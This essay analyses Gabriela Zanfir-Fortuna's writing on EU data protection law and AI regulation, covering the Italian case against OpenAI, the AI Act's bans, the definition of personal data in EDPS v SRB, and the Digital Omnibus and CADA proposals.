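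Regulators had already ordered similar disclosures before the ruling. The 2022 study describes Austrian and Icelandic decisions that required companies to reveal which inputs had gone into a person's score, how they had affected it and why the person had received that score. The study also found that most authorities thought people could demand this information only about decisions covered by Article 22, but the Austrian authority had once ordered it for a marketing score, regardless of the score's effects. The new ruling does not settle this disagreement because Dun & Bradstreet's assessment was a decision under Article 22, so the Court did not have to address it.

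### Is data protection law the right tool?

Some scholars doubt that any of this is adequate for AI. In *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, a Stanford University white paper, King and Meinhardt (2024) focus mainly on the huge amounts of data that developers collect to train AI. Current laws build on the Fair Information Practices, a decades-old set of principles such as telling people what data an organisation collects and why. King and Meinhardt argue that these laws do too little about AI's demand for data, which creates risks for society as well as for individuals. They would make collection opt-in and require more openness about where training data come from. The American law professor Daniel Solove is more hopeful. In *AI & Privacy*, he argues that existing privacy law "falls far short" on AI but that a better-designed version could do a great deal.

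"The Thin Red Line" convincingly answers the narrower criticism that Article 22 misses most real systems because they handle only part of a decision and leave the rest to staff. Other GDPR rules apply to those systems, as the Hungarian bank case shows. The paper answers King and Meinhardt less well. Ana can ask a lender to explain her score, but similar requests from individuals will not do much about the collection of data from millions of people. Zanfir-Fortuna claims that the law already applies to AI, which can be true even if the law is not enough.

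### Generative AI and the Italian case against OpenAI

She presented that claim to computer scientists on 26 February 2024 in a talk called "Unregulated? Think Again", about how privacy law already applies to generative AI. She gave it at the Privacy Preserving AI workshop, during the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Vancouver. FPF lists the talk as a keynote, but the workshop listed it as one of four invited talks.

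Her abstract opened with Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and went on to investigations in Canada, South Korea, Japan, Brazil, Poland and the US. She complained that the public was paying attention to AI summits about "vague future AI governance frameworks" while regulators were already at work. The investigations show that many authorities believed they could act against generative AI. How much they constrain companies depends on what follows, and the Italian case has since gone badly for the regulator.

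On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy. In April it suspended the ban and ordered several changes, including a public information campaign. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros. According to the Garante, OpenAI had started training its models on personal data without first identifying a legal ground, had told people too little about the training and had no system for checking users' ages. It also accused the company of not reporting the breach and not running the campaign.

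On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the entire order because the Garante no longer had the power to issue it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company based in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority when its use of data affects people in several countries. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But in February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante began formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base. The Garante passed the continuing breaches to the Irish authority and kept those it considered complete. The court rejected this division and, following a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, held that a pending case must move to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made.

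OpenAI had raised nine other objections, including one about whether the GDPR applied to it when ChatGPT launched. The Tribunale di Roma did not rule on them, so its judgment does not contradict Zanfir-Fortuna's view that data protection law covers generative AI. It does make the law look less effective in practice than her talk suggested. The ban got OpenAI to cooperate within weeks, but three years later no court had ruled in the case on whether the company trained its models lawfully. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged breaches (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026).

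The same month, a court in Luxembourg annulled a 746 million euro fine on Amazon. The judges confirmed that the company had broken the GDPR but found that the regulator had not considered whether Amazon had been negligent, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Anyone who collects regulators' decisions has to keep checking how they fared on appeal, and sometimes whether they are still public. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Rome court had suspended the OpenAI fine in March 2025 and that the Garante later removed the decision from its website.

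## Analysis of new EU laws on data and AI

Since 2020 the EU has passed laws on digital markets, online platforms, data sharing and AI, and nearly all of them overlap with the GDPR. Much of Zanfir-Fortuna's recent writing is about this overlap, and since late 2025 she has also analysed the Commission's plans to change the GDPR itself.

The AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. Since February 2025, it has banned a few practices, such as social scoring. It also sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as the software banks use to score borrowers. Companies that offer chatbots mainly have to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Most other systems are subject to no new requirements.

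The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, has two parts. The part that amends the AI Act took effect in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. It also banned AI tools that make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The part that would amend the GDPR is still a draft. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October. *EU:s nya dataskyddsregler* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament have tabled 1,840 amendments.

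### "Follow the (personal) Data"

In *Follow the (personal) Data*, Zanfir-Fortuna (2024) argued that data protection law is "inevitably the cornerstone" of every EU law on digital conduct that involves personal data. She concluded that data protection law and the authorities that enforce it remain central to protecting people from the risks of technologies that use their data, no matter how many laws on digital conduct the EU passes.

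Her claim can be checked against the laws. The Digital Markets Act stops the largest platforms from combining a person's data across services without consent, and takes its definition of consent from the GDPR. The Digital Services Act (DSA) bars online platforms from targeting adverts with profiles based on sensitive data, and uses the GDPR's definitions of profiling and sensitive data. The Data Governance Act sets rules for neutral intermediaries in data sharing, and the Data Act lets people obtain the data their connected devices produce. If either Act conflicts with data protection law, data protection law prevails. The AI Act includes a provision that it "shall not affect" the GDPR.

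This supports "cornerstone" well, though the argument does not apply to the many uses of non-personal data that the Data Act covers, such as wind turbine readings. "Inevitably" is harder to defend, because Parliament and the member states can amend the GDPR like any other regulation. They cannot, however, use ordinary legislation to remove the right to data protection in Article 8 of the EU Charter, which is probably why she gives that article so much weight.

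She relied on CJEU rulings and on opinions written mainly by the EDPS, which has an obvious reason to see data protection as central. The chapter also appeared in the EDPS's anniversary book, *Two decades of personal data protection* (2024). In the introduction, the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, took the chapter as further evidence that the EU needed a new "Digital Clearinghouse", a forum where data protection, competition and consumer authorities would coordinate their work.

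Zanfir-Fortuna testified on the draft Data Governance Act before LIBE, the European Parliament's civil liberties committee. The Sedona Conference's biography gives neither the date nor her arguments, but she may have spoken at the committee's hearing of 17 March 2021. Wiewiórowski presented a joint opinion from the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board at that hearing (*LIBE Committee hearing on the Data Governance Act*, 2021). The two bodies were worried that the proposal was inconsistent with the GDPR.

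A later ruling strengthens the chapter's argument. In *Russmedia*, from December 2025, the CJEU held that an online marketplace was a joint controller of personal data in a user's advert and had duties of its own when the data were sensitive. Platforms had mainly thought of their responsibility for users' posts in terms of the EU's liability rules for online services. Some commentators feared that platforms would now have to monitor everything. Zanfir-Fortuna (2025) replied on Bluesky, where she posts "strictly personal views", that the Court had expressly said the duty was not one of general monitoring. The same week she contrasted the first DSA fine, 120 million euros for X, with far larger GDPR fines on Meta and Amazon. The Amazon fine has since fallen on appeal.

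### The AI Act's bans and the GDPR

FPF began a series on the AI Act's banned practices in early 2026. Zanfir-Fortuna's profile on the FPF website lists the first post as hers, though she may have had co-authors.

That post, in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, stresses that the Act bans uses of AI rather than technologies. A credit score, for example, may be banned social scoring or only high-risk, depending on how a company produces and uses it. Either way, the company must also comply with Article 22 GDPR, and complying with one law does not guarantee compliance with the other.

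The post also leaves open which law prevails when a company uses AI in a way that the AI Act bans but that qualifies for an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR, such as explicit consent. The question arises because the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, and the post suggests that the European Data Protection Board issue guidelines. The conflict is probably less serious than it looks. An exception in Article 22 lifts the GDPR's own prohibition but does not give the company a right to make the automated decision, so the company can obey both laws by not making it. A defendant could still use the "shall not affect" wording to argue otherwise, and no court has ruled on the point.

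In early 2026 the show notes of the podcast *Masters of Privacy* listed the "birth defects" of the AI Act among the subjects of an interview with Zanfir-Fortuna, though the phrase may be the host's. The FPF post identifies specific defects. The Act excludes research and development before a product reaches the market, yet the Commission's guidelines treat "in-house development" as covered. Enforcement is also scattered. Ireland planned to divide enforcement of the bans among its central bank, its workplace relations body, its media regulator, its data protection authority and others. A year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them.

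### Scraping facial images, under both laws

Suppose Ana, the customer from the earlier examples, has a holiday photo on a public profile. A company's AI crawler copies it along with millions of other photos of faces, and the company builds a database that lets clients look up a stranger from a snapshot.

In the fifth post of the series, which has no byline, the Future of Privacy Forum lists four conditions for the AI Act's ban to apply. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system, the system must create or expand a facial recognition database, it must do so by untargeted scraping, and the images must come from the internet or CCTV. Ana's case meets all four. The company cannot defend its database by arguing that it is useful, because the ban does not allow competing interests to be weighed. The ban also has no exception for the police.

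Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to copy a photo that someone has posted, and it must meet stricter conditions if it uses the person's face to identify them. Posting the photo does not count as consent to this. The person also has rights to notice, access and erasure. The American company Clearview AI built a database of such photos to identify people. The Italian and French authorities each fined it 20 million euros in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it another 30 million in 2024. Italy had also ordered it to stop collecting data and delete what it had, so the later fines suggest that one authority's order was not enough to change the business.

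The ban is simpler to apply and carries higher maximum fines, at 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, against 20 million or 4% under the GDPR. But it is narrower, since it does not cover voice recordings, scraping without AI, or the collection of faces to train a model that generates fictitious people. FPF sees a possible gap for the police, because the ban covers creating or expanding a database but apparently not searching an existing one. Even there, the EU's separate data protection law for police lets them use biometric data only where strictly necessary, a test that untargeted scraping is unlikely to meet. The example supports Zanfir-Fortuna's chapter, because Ana could rely on data protection law in most situations that the AI Act does not cover.

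### EDPS v SRB and the definition of personal data

That example holds only if the photo is personal data. In September 2025 the CJEU ruled on when coded information counts as personal data, in a case between the EDPS and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks.

Burton, a lawyer in private practice, explains the facts in *Rethinking Personal Data*, a guest post for FPF. After the collapse of Banco Popular in 2017, the SRB asked former shareholders and creditors for their views on compensation and received more than 23,000 comments. It sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte with code numbers in place of names, and kept the key. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

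The Court held that a personal opinion is always personal data about its author. The coded comments therefore remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify the people who wrote them. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected the comments. The parties withdrew the case in December 2025, so the ruling stands, according to Lewis Silkin's *It's nothing personal* (2025).

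On 8 December Zanfir-Fortuna published a long summary of the case on her personal blog, pdpEcho, covering both the CJEU's ruling and the lower EU court's 2023 judgment. She wrote on Bluesky that the ruling needed close study because "it might be used to upend the whole data protection system". The same day she shared a video about investigators who found a Russian spy through the spy's cat, calling it a case study in the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone.

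The Commission had already proposed writing its own interpretation of the ruling into the GDPR. Under the draft, coded data would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the people behind it, even if the organisation later passes the data to someone who can. In "2026: A Year at the Crossroads", a January essay for FPF, Zanfir-Fortuna called this change perhaps the most consequential for the rest of the world.

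Suppose a shop gives an analytics company the order histories of Ana and its other customers, with code numbers in place of names. The company cannot tell who Ana is, but it sells the histories to an advertising firm that can match the codes to email addresses. On Burton's reading of the ruling, the prospect of such a sale can make the histories personal data. Under the Commission's draft, the analytics company could sell or publish them without any GDPR duties. The advertising firm would still have to comply with the GDPR, but Ana might not know that it had her data.

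She also argued that the change would leave authorities little room to apply the Court's test case by case. Brazil, China, India and California have all adopted much of the GDPR's definition, so she expected a narrower definition to influence their laws over the following years. In December 2025 she had discussed Europe's role as a model for other countries on Alan Chapell's podcast, *The Monopoly Report*.

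The EDPS and the European Data Protection Board welcomed much of the package but objected to the new definition, according to Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data under the GDPR* (2026). *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that a Council text then rejected the Commission's approach on 20 February 2026. The Council's October position keeps the present definition and only clarifies what counts as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

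Analysis of a draft law can show what its wording would do, where it conflicts with other laws and which terms it leaves undefined, but not whether a clause will survive negotiations or how judges will later read it. Zanfir-Fortuna identified a clause that mattered and made her forecast conditional on its becoming law. Even the Commission's statements were a poor guide to what would happen. In January 2025 two of its representatives, one of them on a panel she moderated, told a Brussels conference that it had no intention of reopening the GDPR.

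### AI training and the dispute over reform

The Commission also wants to make it easier to develop AI with personal data. The GDPR already lets a controller use data without consent for its "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests outweigh them. The draft would state that developing and operating an AI system can be such an interest, except where national law requires consent.

A second change concerns sensitive data. Developers who collect text from the web may pick up a forum post in which Ana discusses her diabetes. Goodwin's *Cutting Through Complexity* (2025) explains that developers would have to try to find and remove such data. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could keep the data but would have to prevent the system from disclosing them.

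In her January essay, Zanfir-Fortuna objected more to how the Commission had drafted the two changes than to the changes themselves. The GDPR applies in the same way to a filing cabinet and a neural network, and she thought the express references to "AI systems" could end technology-neutral data protection law. She later pointed out that the sensitive data exception covers operating AI as well as training it. This matters because a chatbot may keep handling people's health data for years after its training ends.

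She also questioned whether the law can keep treating data as separate items once a model has been trained on them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, but did not explain how someone might exercise their rights over a model. In November 2025 a Munich court held in a copyright case that a language model's weights contained copies of song lyrics. An appeal is pending. Zanfir-Fortuna thought such decisions might push the law towards regulating whole models or prove too complicated to fit into it.

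Supporters of reform point to the burden of the present rules. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that favours market-based policy, says the GDPR has become harder to apply and less predictable to enforce. It thinks the changes on personal data and legitimate interests deserve broad support. The legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz makes the best case for reform. In *Podcast with Eric Seufert on the EU's GDPR/AI reform package*, Barczentewicz describes losses that never appear in a company's accounts, such as products that founders abandon because a lawyer calls them too risky. This is plausible, especially for small firms, but abandoned products are hard to count. The argument also supports clearer rules at least as much as weaker ones.

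European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, took the opposite view in *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025). It objected that the Commission had neither assessed the effect on fundamental rights nor produced credible evidence that reopening the law would make it more certain. The Commission's call for evidence had not mentioned changing the GDPR. This is a strong objection to the process, though it does not show that every amendment is bad. Max Schrems made the best argument against the new definition. Linklaters' *The EU Digital Omnibuses, AI and the Amish* quotes him comparing it to a gun law that covers only owners who admit they intend to shoot. Under that definition, a company's duties would depend on facts about its abilities that outsiders can rarely check.

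Zanfir-Fortuna is closer to EDRi on the definition and on the lack of consultation, but she does not defend the GDPR exactly as it is. She wrote that data protection must "hold the line and evolve to meet these challenges" or it will dissolve into the newer digital laws.

The Council has met her main concern about the definition, but the AI provisions remain in dispute. In September 2026 Schrems's organisation, noyb, criticised a leaked paper from Ireland, which was chairing the Council's negotiations. noyb's *KI* (2026) accuses Ireland of putting AI companies' profits ahead of fundamental rights. In November the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, insisted that simplification "does not mean deregulation", as Duball reports in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (2026).

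### The Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). Most commentary focused on its rules about which cloud services governments may buy. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *CADA*, Zanfir-Fortuna examined the parts meant to promote AI. She considered them a fundamental shift in how the EU regulates AI.

These parts place almost no duties on companies. Governments would have to adopt a national cloud and AI strategy within a year of the law's entry into force, set up centres to spread the use of AI, and designate at least one zone with faster permits for data centres within six months. They and the Commission would also have to find computing power for selected European projects on the most advanced AI. She compared this with the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan and Japan's AI Promotion Act, which also direct governments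 to act and require little of companies.

The draft would also write an "AI first" principle into law. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen introduced the idea in an October 2025 speech, saying that a company or public office with a new problem should first ask how AI can help. CADA refers to the principle "as defined" in the Commission's Apply AI Strategy, but Zanfir-Fortuna found that the strategy describes an AI first "policy" and does not clearly define it. As drafted, governments would have to plan in line with an unclear principle, and a court might struggle to decide whether an agency that considered AI and rejected it had complied.

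She thought the provisions on training data showed a new strategic goal. National strategies would have to prevent "data bottlenecks" for AI developers, and other provisions promote the reuse of health records and the sharing of data between public services. She noted that where the draft says only "data", it means personal data too. The draft encourages protective techniques, such as training a model on data that stay with each hospital. She also saw these provisions as building on the Digital Omnibus, so their effect depends partly on GDPR amendments that may not pass.

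Her most original suggestion is that CADA could work better, and meet less resistance, because the EU already has AI safety rules. A hospital may be more willing to share records or buy a diagnostic system if the law requires developers to test for errors and manage risks. She presented this as a possibility and offered no evidence that safety rules have had this effect elsewhere. She also acknowledged that the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems have been delayed. If CADA passes quickly, governments could promote AI in hospitals and public offices before those duties apply.
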